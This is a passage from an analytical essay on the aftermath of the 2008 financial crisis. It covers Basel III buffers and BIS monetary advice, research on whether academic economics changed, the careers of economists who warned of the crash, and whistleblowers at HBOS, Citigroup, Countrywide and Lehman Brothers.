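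Baker (2017), in *Political Economy and the Paradoxes of Macroprudential Regulation*, attributes the difference partly to American officials being less willing than British ones to accept that financial markets are naturally unstable. They concentrated on testing whether individual banks could survive a bad recession and on the problem of banks that are too big to fail.

The pandemic provided better evidence for the buffer than the Swiss boom had. *Streamlining financial regulation while safeguarding stability and tackling new risks* (Hernández de Cos, 2026) cites studies in which banks lent more after regulators released capital requirements in 2020. Banks were more reluctant to use other reserves that regulators could not formally release, partly because they worried how investors would react. Hernández de Cos runs the BIS, so he has an interest in the result, but the result fits the buffer's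 official purpose of helping banks through a bust.

Some scholars think the macroprudential turn was mostly for show. ODI's *Taming the Cycles of Finance* summarises their arguments. Eric Helleiner treats "macroprudential" as little more than rhetoric, and Domenico Lombardi and Manuela Moschella describe the G20's endorsement in 2009 as symbolic politics. Geoffrey Underhill thinks the financial industry used its power to weaken the reform. Sharon Gilad made a milder criticism in a 2014 review of Baker's work for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. She noted that Basel III added the new tools to the old system without abandoning banks' own risk models. Regulators had little experience with the tools, banks lobbied hard, and nobody wanted to demand much more capital during a weak recovery.

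The charge of symbolism fits the buffer in the United States but not bank capital as a whole. Hernández de Cos reports that equity at large international banks rose from 3.5 percent of total assets in 2011 to 6.1 percent. The BIS can claim only part of the credit, because most of the increase came from permanent requirements, which many governments wanted for their own reasons. Baker finds that the BIS most clearly influenced the rules that vary over the cycle, which were a fairly small part of the programme.

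By 2025 governments were relaxing some of the requirements. In November 2025 American regulators approved a lower leverage requirement for the largest banks, which took effect in April 2026. The leverage requirement sets a minimum for capital regardless of how risky a bank's assets are. In December the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for the banking system's capital requirements from 14 to 13 percent of risk-weighted assets. Parts of Basel III had still not come into force in some countries.

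Hernández de Cos responded in March 2026 by distinguishing between simplifying the rules and weakening them. He accepted that the Basel rules, at about 1,850 pages, had become too complicated. But he argued that governments should finish implementing Basel III before judging it, and that current capital levels were within the range that most studies recommend. The changes so far leave banks with far more capital than they had before the crisis. They also show how an international standard can weaken without anyone repealing it, because each country decides how much of it to apply.

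### The argument over interest rates

The insiders' ideas never took hold in monetary policy. In 2011 Paul Tucker, then deputy governor of the Bank of England, said he made different assumptions about markets in different parts of his job. For setting interest rates, he thought it reasonable to assume that the main markets were efficient most of the time. For financial stability, he encouraged his staff to think of the same markets as inefficient and prone to herding. A BIS official told Baker that this split was not "tenable" (*Varieties of Economic Crisis, Varieties of Ideational Change*, 2015).

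Baker offers two explanations for this. A sudden banking collapse clearly shows the need for new banking rules, while the case for a new approach to the whole economy usually builds over years of poor performance. Central banks also had more to lose from changing their models of inflation, which justified their independent control of interest rates, whereas the new theory of financial instability gave them additional powers. The BIS's success with regulation may have made its other aim harder to achieve, because central bankers who have a separate tool for booms can avoid using interest rates to control them.

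White kept arguing for that other aim. He had a platform at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, where he chaired a committee that reviews members' economies. In articles listed on Project Syndicate's *William White* page, he called the focus on stable prices a "dangerous delusion" in 2017 and warned about high debt in 2018. Hawkes (2016) interviewed him for *Look out, we are heading for a crash again*. White was still publishing on the framework for monetary policy in June 2026. Central banks did raise interest rates sharply in 2022, but they did so because inflation had returned.

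After the crisis, the BIS repeatedly advised central banks to move away from very low interest rates. In its June 2011 annual report, it called for tighter monetary policy around the world, citing inflation and financial risks, when American unemployment was still about 9 percent. Critics replied that this would keep people out of work to prevent a danger that might not exist. *New Monetary Policy Revolution* (2021), published by Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research, compares the BIS's view of easy money with the IMF's. It concludes that the "Jeremiahs" who had expected the policy to leave unemployment high and end in financial ruin were wrong.

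Sweden's experience supported the critics. Its central bank raised its main interest rate from 0.25 percent in 2010 to 2 percent in 2011, partly because officials were worried about household debt. Inflation then fell close to zero, and by early 2015 the bank had cut the rate below zero. One country's experience cannot settle the question, but it shows that raising rates to restrain a boom can do harm even when officials have good reason to worry about debt.

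Borio answered that regulation would not be enough on its own, because lending moves from banks to firms that the rules do not cover, while interest rates affect every lender. He also doubted that cheap money would help as much after a crash as its supporters hoped, since people with too much debt want to repay it rather than borrow more. In its 2016 annual report, the BIS advised governments and central banks to act more strongly against booms and "less persistently against financial busts". White had already argued more generally in 2008 that officials should pay most attention to the worst outcome, because cleaning up after a crash might not work.

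These answers explain why low rates could be dangerous but not how long the danger might take to appear, which makes them hard to test. Events since 2021 have supported the BIS's view a little. When rates rose in 2022, bonds that banks had bought while rates were low lost much of their value, and in 2023 such losses helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank and other American lenders. But governments and central banks contained those failures, and the economy kept growing.

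## The view that the establishment survives: economics after 2008

Some of the central bankers who gained new powers after 2008 had rejected the BIS's advice before the crisis. One of them, Ben Bernanke, ran the Federal Reserve until 2014. People who believe that the establishment survives its own mistakes point to careers like his. They also argue that academic economists kept using much the same methods and ignoring the outsiders who had warned of the crisis. Their evidence is strong on careers but more mixed on ideas, because mainstream economists did begin to pay more attention to banks and debt.

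### Who kept their posts

In March 2007 Bernanke told Congress that the damage from subprime mortgages seemed likely to be contained. President Obama nominated him for a second term anyway, and the Senate confirmed him in January 2010 by 70 votes to 30, the most votes against any Fed chairman up to then. After leaving the Fed, he joined the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and advised the hedge fund Citadel and the bond manager Pimco.

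Timothy Geithner ran the New York Fed from 2003 to 2009 and the Treasury from 2009 to 2013. He then became president of the private equity firm Warburg Pincus (Associated Press, 2013). He is now its chairman, and according to Georgetown University's *Timothy Geithner* he also chairs Yale's programme on financial stability.

Lawrence Summers, who had dismissed Rajan's warning, returned from the White House to one of Harvard's most distinguished chairs and later joined the board of OpenAI. He lost these positions only when his ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein came to light, a matter unrelated to the 2008 crisis. Fortune's *Larry Summers to resign from Harvard with Epstein ties under review* (2026) reports that the American Economic Association banned him for life in December 2025. He faces no accusation of wrongdoing, according to The EduLedger's *Larry Summers resigns from Harvard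 amid Epstein ties capping controversial academic career*.

The latest example is Kevin Warsh, a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011 and a close ally of Bernanke during the crisis. In September 2008, the month Lehman failed, he was still worried about inflation, according to Bloomberg Law's *What to Expect From Kevin Warsh at the Federal Reserve* (2026). The Senate confirmed him as chairman of the Fed in May 2026, by 54 to 45. Axios' *Kevin Warsh confirmed to lead Federal Reserve* (2026) describes him as an increasingly sharp critic of the Fed, but he mainly blames it for taking on too many tasks and for letting inflation surge in 2021 and 2022, not for missing the financial crisis.

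Missing the crisis clearly did not disqualify anyone from high office, though some people and institutions suffered for it. The heads of several large banks lost their jobs, Congress abolished the agency that had supervised savings banks, and Britain broke up its financial regulator. There was also a case for keeping Bernanke and Geithner in 2009, because they knew the emergency programmes they had built, and Bernanke had spent much of his academic career studying the Great Depression. That argument does less to explain the posts people received after the emergency.

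### What economists published before and after

Aigner, Aistleitner and colleagues (2018), in *The Focus of Academic Economics*, tested whether the crisis had changed what economists write about. They collected 443,424 articles from 417 journals and compared those from 2001 to 2006 with those from 2008 to 2013. In the 99 journals with suitable data, 13 of the 15 most common keywords before the crisis were still in the top 15 afterwards. "Financial crisis" rose from 132nd place to about 12th, and its frequency quadrupled from roughly one article in 500. The only other newcomer was "innovation". Across all keywords, popularity before and after the crisis had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match.

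They also compared the 400 or so papers that economists cited most in each period, and found 251 on both lists. If economists had gone back to neglected warnings, some older papers should have joined the second list. Fifteen papers from before 1990 did, but only four were about finance. One of the four was by Kenneth French and Eugene Fama, the best-known defender of the theory that financial markets price assets efficiently.

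Hyman Minsky had argued that crises come from the normal working of finance, because long periods of calm encourage the borrowing that eventually ends them. Citations of his two main books rose slightly across the whole sample, but no article in the five most prestigious journals cited either one. Articles in those journals more often cited Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's history of American money, a mainstream classic. Aigner and colleagues conclude that most economists came to treat the crisis as an outside shock, in which lenders had misjudged risks and cash suddenly dried up.

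These numbers probably understate the change. Research takes years to publish, so a comparison that ends in 2013 misses many projects that began after Lehman's collapse. Keywords also cannot show whether an article on "monetary policy" uses an old model or a new one. The keyword data exclude the *American Economic Review*, which did not supply any. Two of the four researchers received funding from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, which promotes alternatives to the mainstream, although that does not make their counts wrong.

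*Exploring the Shape of Economics* (Baccini, Barabesi and Debernardi, 2025) compared economics journals in 2006, 2012 and 2019, linking those that shared editors, authors or cited works, or that published similar abstracts. It combined these links into one map for each year, and the map hardly changed. Shared editors had the most influence on its shape, which fits the idea that editors decide who belongs to a field by choosing what to publish. Heterodox journals formed a group of 33, the same size as the group containing the most prestigious journals. Baccini and colleagues think heterodox authors discuss the work in the leading journals, while authors in those journals ignore heterodox work.

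Economists' beliefs could have changed even though the map stayed stable. If authors in every macroeconomics journal had added banks to their models at the same time, the journals would have stayed as close to one another as before. But the map would probably have changed if heterodox economists had moved to the centre of the profession after the crisis.

### Mirowski's explanation

Philip Mirowski, a historian of economics, believes that the crisis strengthened mainstream economics. In *Mumbo Jumble*, an extract from his 2013 book on the subject, he wrote that mainstream economists had "only become more dominant in academia and in government". The most important of the four reasons he gave is that leading economists had close and often lucrative ties to banks and the Federal Reserve, so the bank rescues protected them too. If governments had broken up the big banks, he argued, journalists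 would have looked harder at the economists who had advised them.

His next reason was that universities had become more commercial and relied on economists to run them, as Harvard had with Summers. He also thought economists saw little wrong with undisclosed payments from industry, because their theories treat self-interest as normal. The 2010 film *Inside Job* embarrassed the profession over such payments, but in his view the American Economic Association responded only with platitudes. Finally, he argued that wealthy interests paid for so many rival explanations of the crisis that the public could not tell whom to blame.

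Mirowski admitted that the link between commercial universities and the rise of economists still needed proof. His account explains why the profession avoided a reckoning, but the later evidence does not show that it became "more dominant". The studies of journals found that the same economists and departments kept their leading positions, but not that their dominance increased.

### What happened to the heterodox warners

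Wynne Godley, Steve Keen, Dean Baker and Ann Pettifor are credited with warning of the crisis from outside the mainstream, but none gained high office.

Godley had once advised the British Treasury and was working with the Levy Economics Institute when he gave his warnings. He died in May 2010, aged 83, too soon to benefit much from having been right, but others have continued to use his method. He built models in which every debt is also somebody else's asset, so an economist can see when households are borrowing at a rate they cannot keep up. Researchers at the Bank of England published a model of this kind for Britain in 2016. This continued use meets the test for lasting influence on ideas, although few policymakers rely on such models.

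Keen, a professor at the University of Western Sydney, began warning about private debt in late 2005. In 2010, readers of a heterodox journal voted him an award for his foresight. In an interview, *From finance to climate crisis* (Keen and Morgan, 2021), he explains that the university closed its economics programme in 2012 and made all five economics professors redundant, including him. After the government removed limits on student numbers, students had gone elsewhere, and first-choice applications had fallen from at least 120 to 16.

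Kingston University in London hired Keen in 2014 to lead its school of economics, politics and history. In the university's announcement (Kingston University, 2014), he estimated that only about four departments in the world taught economics the way he intended to. Three years later Kingston was cutting staff too, and Keen had to choose between teaching four times as much and taking a 75 percent pay cut. He took the pay cut and asked the public for monthly donations. He left Kingston in 2018, and by about 2020 some 1,500 supporters were giving him roughly $9,000 a month, about as much as his old salary.

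Keen blames changes in university funding for both losses, not hostility to his warning. His colleagues in Sydney, who were not famous for predicting a crash, lost their jobs too. But he adds that heterodox economists mostly find work at low-ranked universities, which suffer when students can go elsewhere. Being right brought him enough public attention to make a living from, but not a job at a more secure university.

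Baker co-founded the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a small Washington think tank, in 1999 and warned of a housing bubble from 2002. After the crash he stayed at the think tank and was a frequent commentator, but he did not hold a senior government post. Pettifor, who published *The Coming First World Debt Crisis* in 2006, came closer to power. In 2015 the new leadership of Britain's Labour Party put her on a panel of economic advisers, alongside the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz. But Labour was in opposition, and the panel broke up after about a year.

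The crisis also produced new organisations. The investor George Soros pledged $50 million in 2009 to found the Institute for New Economic Thinking. Students at the University of Manchester started a Post-Crash Economics Society, and in 2014 dozens of student groups signed an international appeal for courses that covered more than one school of thought. The most successful new course, a free textbook called *The Economy*, gives more space to inequality and financial instability than older textbooks did. Some student campaigners were disappointed that it still relied mostly on mainstream theory.

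### How the mainstream changed from within

Mainstream economists can reply that they did learn from the crisis, and that they improved their models instead of replacing them. Before 2008, many central banks used models in which households and firms plan ahead and random shocks disturb the economy. Most of these models had no banks, because they assumed savings flow easily to anyone with a good use for them. Economists now more often include "financial frictions", which are obstacles to borrowing, such as a lender's demand for collateral.

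Frictions can turn a small loss into a large one. Suppose a firm owns $100 of assets, bought with $80 of borrowed money and $20 of its own. If the assets lose 10 percent of their value, they are worth $90, and the firm's own share falls to $10. If its lenders allow at most $5 of assets for each $1 of the firm's own money, it can now hold only $50 of assets and must sell $40 worth. When many firms do this at once, prices fall again and force more sales.

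Glandon, Kuttner and colleagues (2021), in *Macroeconomic Research, Present and Past*, read 1,894 articles from ten leading journals to see how macroeconomics had changed since 1980. In the journals they could follow for the whole period, the share of articles that included financial frictions, or banks and similar firms, fell from 26 percent in 1980 to 17 percent in 1990, then rose to 42 percent by 2016–2018. The rise started well before the crisis and then sped up.

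Daniel Levy and two colleagues found a quicker but less lasting response in 14,270 working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a network of mostly American economists. In a summary on VoxEU, an economics site, they report that only 6 to 7 percent of papers in 2006 and 2007 mentioned a crisis in their opening paragraphs, including just one of the 92 papers from the asset pricing programme in 2007. The overall share peaked at 17.8 percent in 2011 and fell to between 12 and 14 percent by 2015 and 2016, still about twice the level before the crash.

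Economics did change after 2008, but economists mostly added finance to the kind of model they already used. Glandon and colleagues found that this general type of model was still becoming more common and appeared in nearly half of the articles from 2016 to 2018. They found only 12 articles using agent-based models, a rival approach that simulates many individuals following simple rules. They left out heterodox journals, so their figures cannot show how much mainstream economists borrowed from outsiders.

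Insiders had begun the work on frictions themselves. NBER's *Program Report* (2019) notes that before 2008 economists were already studying how borrowers' weak finances deepen a crisis. Bernanke and Mark Gertler had published an influential model of this in 1989. Gertler, who had doubted Borio and White's indicators in 2003, helped add banks to the standard models after the crash, so the profession changed its models under the same leaders.

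### The Nobel prizes of 2013 and 2022

Of those who warned of the crisis, Robert Shiller of Yale received the highest academic honour. He added a chapter on the housing boom to the 2005 edition of his book *Irrational Exuberance*, shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2013, and was president of the American Economic Association in 2016. But the Nobel was for research on asset prices, above all his 1981 finding that share prices swing more than later dividends can justify. He shared it with Fama, who doubted that anyone could reliably identify a bubble, and the econometrician Lars Peter Hansen.

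The prize can support either view, because five years after Lehman failed, the committee honoured both a prominent critic of efficient markets and their leading defender. Shiller also had a great advantage over Keen and Baker, since he was already a famous professor at a leading university when he warned about housing.

The 2022 prize went to Bernanke, Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig for research on banks and financial crises. In 1983 Diamond and Dybvig had shown why a run can destroy even a sound bank. A bank's money is tied up in long loans, so the last depositors to withdraw may get nothing, and anyone who expects others to withdraw has good reason to go first. In the same year Bernanke argued that bank failures had helped make the Depression so deep, because the failed banks had known which borrowers were reliable and other lenders did not.

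Critics of the establishment can fairly object that the committee rewarded Ben Bernanke, who ran the Fed when the crisis struck. Defenders can reply that his research helped him respond to it, and that the mainstream had understood bank runs for decades. That defence makes the failure before 2008 harder to excuse, because economists with a good theory of runs did not notice that lenders could run on Bear Stearns as depositors run on a bank. All this research dated from the early 1980s, so neither prize shows that the profession rewards people for warning of a crisis.

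### The argument over austerity

Economists had another chance to influence policy when governments turned to austerity, cutting spending and raising taxes to reduce their deficits. Many economists thought this would prolong the slump, because interest rates were already close to zero and central banks could do little more to offset the cuts. Several governments went ahead anyway, and in 2017 economists argued about why. The political scientist Henry Farrell describes the dispute on the website Good Authority.

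Simon Wren-Lewis, a British macroeconomist who opposed austerity, blamed it on politicians and on economists working for financial firms. He thought politicians and much of the media choose which economists to publicise, and had made a small faction look important. Brad DeLong of Berkeley, who also opposed austerity, replied that this let academics off too easily. He said the mainstream economists the public heard were split, and those who favoured austerity were, if anything, louder. In February 2010, for example, 20 economists, several of them eminent academics, signed a letter to the *Sunday Times* calling for Britain to cut its deficit faster.

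DeLong says economists really did disagree, and Wren-Lewis says politicians picked the ones they liked. Farrell and the economist John Quiggin offer a way to reconcile the two. Early in the crisis, even economists who usually opposed deficits, such as Martin Feldstein, supported more government spending. Germany's government did not want to spend more, but its position became awkward when its own council of economic experts changed sides. Once economists appeared divided, politicians could choose among them. The European Union's finance ministers invited Alberto Alesina, an academic who favoured austerity, to make a widely publicised presentation.

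If this is right, predicting the crash gives an economist little power over what governments do next. Baker and Pettifor both opposed austerity, so governments that had chosen it had no reason to ask for their advice. Labour's leaders chose Pettifor when they wanted advisers who opposed austerity. A correct prediction may help an economist be considered as an adviser, but politicians still choose advisers according to the policy they want.

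### What would show that warning paid

None of this shows whether the people who warned of the crisis gained anything by being right. Aigner and colleagues, Baccini and colleagues, and Glandon and colleagues counted topics, journals and models and did not track individual careers. Comparing Bernanke with Keen does not help much either, because before the crisis began Bernanke was already running the Fed and Keen was teaching at a little-known university.

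A better test would start with a list of economists from 2006 and record what each had predicted by then. Researchers would match each economist who had warned of a crisis with one of similar age, field, university and citation record who had not, then compare their posts, citations and research funding in 2013 and again some years later. If citations had risen by 2013 by 60 percent for those who warned and 50 percent for those who didn't, being right would account for about 10 percentage points of the rise.

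The list would also need people who raised false alarms, such as the economists who expected the dollar to collapse. If they did as well as the people who predicted the housing crash, the reward was for making bold predictions, whether or not they were right. The fairest comparison for Keen would be another heterodox professor at a university that was losing students. Perhaps a dozen people gave clear warnings, so a single appointment like Rajan's could change the result. The test could therefore detect a large reward but probably not a small one.

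## The view that organisations punish internal warners: banks and regulators

Rajan and White annoyed powerful central bankers but kept their jobs. People who warned from inside banks were easier to remove, because they worked for the managers they were criticising and high profits made their warnings look wrong. HBOS, Citigroup, Countrywide and Lehman Brothers all dismissed or sidelined people who had objected to dangerous lending or accounting. Some later received money, and one became treasurer of the World Bank, but few regained their old careers after being proved right.

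### Paul Moore and Angela Smith at HBOS

Paul Moore, a barrister, was head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS. His job was to check that the bank obeyed the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator. In 2004 he told the board that the bank was selling loans and other products faster than it could safely control. In a later memorandum to Parliament, which van Deventer (2009) reprints in *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure*, he compared his position to "a man in a rowing boat trying to slow down an oil tanker". He wrote that the minutes omitted his advice to slow down, and that the finance director reprimanded him for circulating a critical report in full.

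James Crosby, the chief executive, dismissed him that November. Moore sued, and HBOS settled in 2005 for more than £500,000 on condition that he kept quiet, according to the Initiatives of Change obituary *Paul Moore (1958-2020)*. HBOS failed in October 2008 and needed a government rescue. Four months later Moore told his story to a parliamentary committee, where witnesses have legal protection. Crosby, by then deputy chairman of the FSA, resigned at once and later gave up his knighthood. But recruiters ignored Moore, who called himself "toxic waste". He chaired a small online lender for a time from 2012, but never worked in banking again.

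*The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), the official report by the FCA and PRA, which replaced the FSA, is less favourable to Moore. The accounting firm KPMG had investigated his case in 2005. After interviewing 28 people, it concluded that HBOS asked Moore to leave largely because he got on badly with important colleagues, and it found no evidence that he lost his job because he had done it too well. KPMG was also HBOS's auditor and Moore's former employer, and the FCA and PRA thought the bank should have chosen another firm. They still considered the investigation thorough, and Crosby had complained at the time that it was too long and too hostile.

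Moore had also mainly criticised the retail bank, and told the FSA that he worked well with the other divisions. The losses that ruined HBOS came from its corporate, international and treasury divisions, which a parliamentary commission estimated lost enough between them to make the bank insolvent, according to UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"* (2013). Moore was right that HBOS was growing too fast, but he did not identify the loans that would ruin it. KPMG's explanation that he had bad relationships does not rule out his own, because anyone whose job is to object to sales practices will annoy the people who run sales.

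Angela Smith, who oversaw financial and operational risk at HBOS, attracted much less attention. The bank had appointed Jo Dawson as group risk director, although she had no technical background in risk. In March 2005 Smith told the FSA that senior managers gave little weight to improving risk management and that the board had deliberately kept risk management short of resources. FSA staff noted that Smith had wanted Dawson's job, which might explain why she "came across so negatively". They did little to follow up her concerns, and she left the bank that year. Her disappointment was a fair reason for caution, but any critic the bank passed over would have had a personal motive to complain.

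### Richard Bowen and Sherry Hunt at Citigroup

Richard Bowen supervised more than 220 people at Citigroup who checked mortgages the bank was buying from other lenders. For about $50 billion of these loans a year, his staff checked only a sample, and only after the purchase. Citigroup's policy required them to approve at least 95 percent of the sample, and the monthly reports showed that they did.

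In mid-2006 Bowen discovered that the reports counted a loan as approved even if required documents, such as proof of the borrower's income, were missing. In Bowen (2010), *Testimony of Richard M. Bowen, III*, he told the official inquiry into the crisis that only 40 percent of the loans were in order, 55 percent lacked documents and 5 percent broke the bank's lending rules outright. By 2007, he said, more than 80 percent were defective. Many of these borrowers may have been able to pay, but Citigroup had promised investors that the loans it sold them met its standards, so the investors could make it buy back the defective ones.

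Bowen and his manager, Owen Davis, repeatedly warned their superiors. Citigroup reassigned Davis's duties around the end of 2006, and he retired in 2007. On 3 November 2007 Bowen emailed four senior figures, including Robert Rubin, a former treasury secretary who chaired the bank's executive committee. A company lawyer told him, in effect, not to call. By February 2008 Bowen had lost all his responsibilities and was on paid leave, and he left the bank in January 2009. He gave two days of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of documents to the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and says it never contacted him again.

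Citigroup settled Bowen's retaliation complaint as part of a severance package worth less than $1 million, according to *Was This Whistle-Blower Muzzled?* (Cohan, 2013). By then Bowen was teaching accounting at the University of Texas at Dallas. He told Cohan that the inquiry's staff had pressed him to cut names and other details from his testimony. The inquiry lawyer he blamed denied suppressing anything relevant, and the chairman pointed out that the final report featured Bowen's main charges.

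Bowen had been through something similar in 1984, when the largest bank in Oklahoma fired him as chief financial officer after he tried to limit its risks. The bank failed two years later. Government examiners had praised him in writing, and he went on to hold senior banking jobs for many years. Being fired for warning does not always end a career, but few warners have a regulator's praise to show their next employer.

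Sherry Hunt's experience at the same bank was very different. She managed quality checks at Citigroup's mortgage subsidiary, where she found altered income records and signatures that did not match. In January 2011 she watched about 1,000 colleagues applaud three employees who had won an award for overturning her department's findings. Insurance Journal (2012) reports that she complained to the personnel department in March and sued in August. She was still on the bank's payroll in February 2012, when Citigroup paid $158.3 million to settle the case. Her share was $31 million before taxes and legal fees.

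Hunt sued under the False Claims Act, which pays part of the proceeds to people who expose fraud against the American government. Citigroup had obtained government insurance for thousands of loans that did not qualify for it. Bowen had found much the same problem in 2006, when 70 percent of a sample of risky government-backed loans proved defective, but he had reported it to his managers. Hunt did not really warn of the crisis, since she complained more than two years after Lehman collapsed. By then the government had paid out on the bad loans, so it had a strong reason to join her lawsuit.

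### Eileen Foster at Countrywide

Eileen Foster ran fraud investigations at Countrywide, the largest American mortgage lender. In 2007 her team found that staff at Boston-area branches had invented borrowers' incomes and copied signatures onto forms. Countrywide closed six branches, and 44 of their roughly 60 employees resigned or lost their jobs. Foster came to believe that the same fraud was happening across the country, and that the department for employee complaints was punishing people who reported it. According to the Ridenhour Prizes' *Truth-Telling Prize Recipient, 2012*, executives responded to her evidence by having that department investigate her.

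Bank of America bought Countrywide in July 2008 and fired Foster on 8 September, a week before Lehman failed. She refused an offer of $228,000 for her silence and took more than two years to find another job, at a credit union. In September 2011 the Labor Department ordered Bank of America to reinstate her and pay about $930,000 (OSHA, *US Department of Labor finds Bank of America in violation of Sarbanes-Oxley*, 2011). The bank appealed, and told the Los Angeles Times (2011) that it had dismissed her only because of her management style. HBOS's defenders had explained Moore's dismissal in much the same way, but in Foster's case government investigators sided with the employee.

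Other Countrywide employees also did best when their cases involved government losses. Hagens Berman, a law firm, reports that its client Kyle Lagow received over $14.5 million after a False Claims Act case about inflated house valuations. Michael Winston, an executive who refused to mislead a credit rating agency, sued over his dismissal instead. A jury awarded him $3.8 million, but Bowen writes that an appeals court overturned the verdict two years later.

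### Two warners at Lehman Brothers

Lehman Brothers removed its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, in 2007, after she had objected to some of its largest and riskiest deals. It moved her to a job dealing with regulators and replaced her with its chief financial officer. Her career recovered better than those of the people who gave warnings at HBOS and Citigroup, and she became treasurer of the World Bank in 2011. Senior risk officers may keep a reputation and contacts that middle managers lack, even after losing an argument.

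Matthew Lee, a senior vice president in Lehman's finance department, wrote to his superiors in May 2008 that the bank's accounts might mislead the public. Lehman dismissed him within weeks. He also told its auditors about a practice called "Repo 105", in which Lehman exchanged securities for cash just before a quarter ended and bought them back soon afterwards. Lehman recorded the exchange as a sale and used the cash to pay off debts, so it appeared to have borrowed less than it had. The bankruptcy court's examiner found that Lehman had moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet through Repo 105 in mid-2008. He also found that the auditors met the board's audit committee the day after Lee spoke to them and did not pass on his allegation.

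### Brooksley Born and the derivatives market

Regulators can also silence a fellow regulator. Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a small American agency that oversees derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. In a paper published in May 1998, she asked whether the government should regulate derivatives that banks traded privately with one another. Nobody could see how much risk had built up through these contracts.

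Treasury Secretary Rubin, Greenspan and the head of the SEC publicly opposed her on the same day. Their one serious argument was that the law required many such contracts to trade on an exchange, so even asking whether it applied could make banks doubt that trillions of dollars of existing contracts were enforceable. That September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which held a huge amount of derivatives, almost collapsed, and 14 financial firms had to rescue it. Congress nevertheless barred Born's agency from acting for several months. She left office in 1999, and the next year Congress exempted most of these contracts from regulation, including the kind of insurance against bad debts that later ruined AIG.

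In 2009 the John F. Kennedy Library Foundation gave Born its Profile in Courage Award. She also became a member of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which could investigate the crisis but not make rules. In 2010 Congress gave her old agency power over most private derivatives. The agency still has that power, so her proposal passes the test for lasting influence. But she did not return to run the agency, because Obama had appointed Gary Gensler, who had supported the exemption as a Treasury official in 2000.

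### How a boom removes its critics

Such dismissals may have been common. Rajan told Walker that when he met banks' risk officers in 2007, shortly before the crisis, nobody was discussing the dangers. He asked a sensible-seeming officer from a European bank why, and the man replied, "Anybody who talked about risk is no longer here." One remark from an unnamed banker, recalled years later, cannot show how many risk officers banks removed, but it suggests why warnings might become rarer just as a crisis approaches.

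Suppose that 20 of a bank's 100 risk officers are worried about its lending. Each year of the boom, the bank pushes out 30 percent of the worried officers and replaces them with people who are not worried. After four years, only about five worried officers are left, and some of them stay quiet because they have seen what happens to people who object. A director who consults the risk department then hears almost no disagreement and may conclude that the bank is safe.

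The risk of punishment is greatest in a long boom, because every profitable year makes the warners look more mistaken. A bank can punish them years before they are proved right. Moore had been gone for almost four years when HBOS failed.

Some banks acted on internal warnings. In December 2006 Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer called a meeting because its mortgage traders had lost money for ten days in a row, and the bank began to reduce its exposure. The staff who raised the alarm there had no reason to sue, so their names are less familiar than Moore's or Bowen's. Rajan, a former regulator, also gave Walker a more innocent explanation for neglected warnings: a regulator may receive 150 letters accusing banks of misconduct, and no one knows which letter mattered until a bank fails. That can explain why the FSA and the SEC did so little, but not why banks dismissed the people who wrote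 to them.

### What happens to people who expose fraud, and to those who stay quiet

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 percent of the frauds that outsiders or staff brought to light. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they were fired, resigned under pressure or lost important duties. These were the employees' own accounts, and those who stayed anonymous may have fared better. The frauds also came before the crisis and had little to do with mortgages.

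Financial rewards seemed to make employees more willing to report fraud. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and the False Claims Act often applies, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Hunt and Lagow fit this pattern.

The bankers who created the bad securities suffered much less than the people who had complained about them. *Do Labor Markets Discipline?* (John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Gonzalo Maturana, 2019) compared senior bankers who had worked on mortgage securities with similar colleagues at the same banks who had not. Both groups were about equally likely to keep their jobs, win promotion or find good jobs elsewhere. Even bankers who had signed deals with heavy losses and many misreported loans generally did no worse. Together, the two studies suggest that keeping quiet was better for a banker's career.

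Banks might have gained from listening to internal warnings. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored about 70 large American banking groups on the strength of their risk management. A group scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was among its best-paid executives and its board's risk committee met often. Groups with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better profits and share returns during it. A cautious board might both pay its risk officer well and avoid bad loans, so the officers' work may not explain all of the difference. The result still fits the cases of HBOS and Lehman, which replaced risk specialists with people from other parts of the business.

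### Whether later warners were better protected

Laws against retaliation already covered Moore, Bowen and Foster when they gave their warnings. Britain had protected whistleblowers since 1998, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had protected employees of listed American companies since 2002. These laws helped the three obtain settlements or rulings after they had lost their jobs. In the United States, the Labor Department had ruled for only 21 of 1,500 whistleblowers, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Eileen Foster, Countrywide and the Failure of Corporate Criminal Justice*, though some of the others, like Bowen, may have settled first.

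Congress tried a different approach in 2010. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a person whose information leads to SEC penalties of more than $1 million receives 10 to 30 percent of the money. People can report anonymously through a lawyer, which gives them a chance of keeping their jobs. The SEC received 334 tips in the programme's first two months, according to Ridenhour Prizes, and more than 18,000 in the 2023 financial year. By September 2024 it had awarded over $2.2 billion to 444 people.

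These awards have made some later warners rich, but most tips earn nothing, and the SEC pays only for evidence that someone broke the law. Moore's advice that HBOS should grow more slowly would not have qualified. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the 2010 act's stronger protections apply only to people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who tells only a manager must rely on the older law.

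Trevor Murray's case shows how slowly that law can work. Murray analysed mortgage securities for the Swiss bank UBS, which dismissed him in 2012 after he complained of pressure to make his research more favourable. A jury awarded him about $900,000 in 2017, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that he did not have to prove that the bank meant to retaliate. A year later the appeals court threw out the verdict again because of the judge's instructions to the jury.

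Risk officers have more authority than they had before the crisis. Moore once suggested that someone in his job should report directly to the non-executive directors, and the finance director reprimanded him for it. In 2014 the Federal Reserve required large American banks to have a chief risk officer who reports to both a board committee and the chief executive. Since 2016 large British banks have had to make a non-executive director responsible for protecting whistleblowers.

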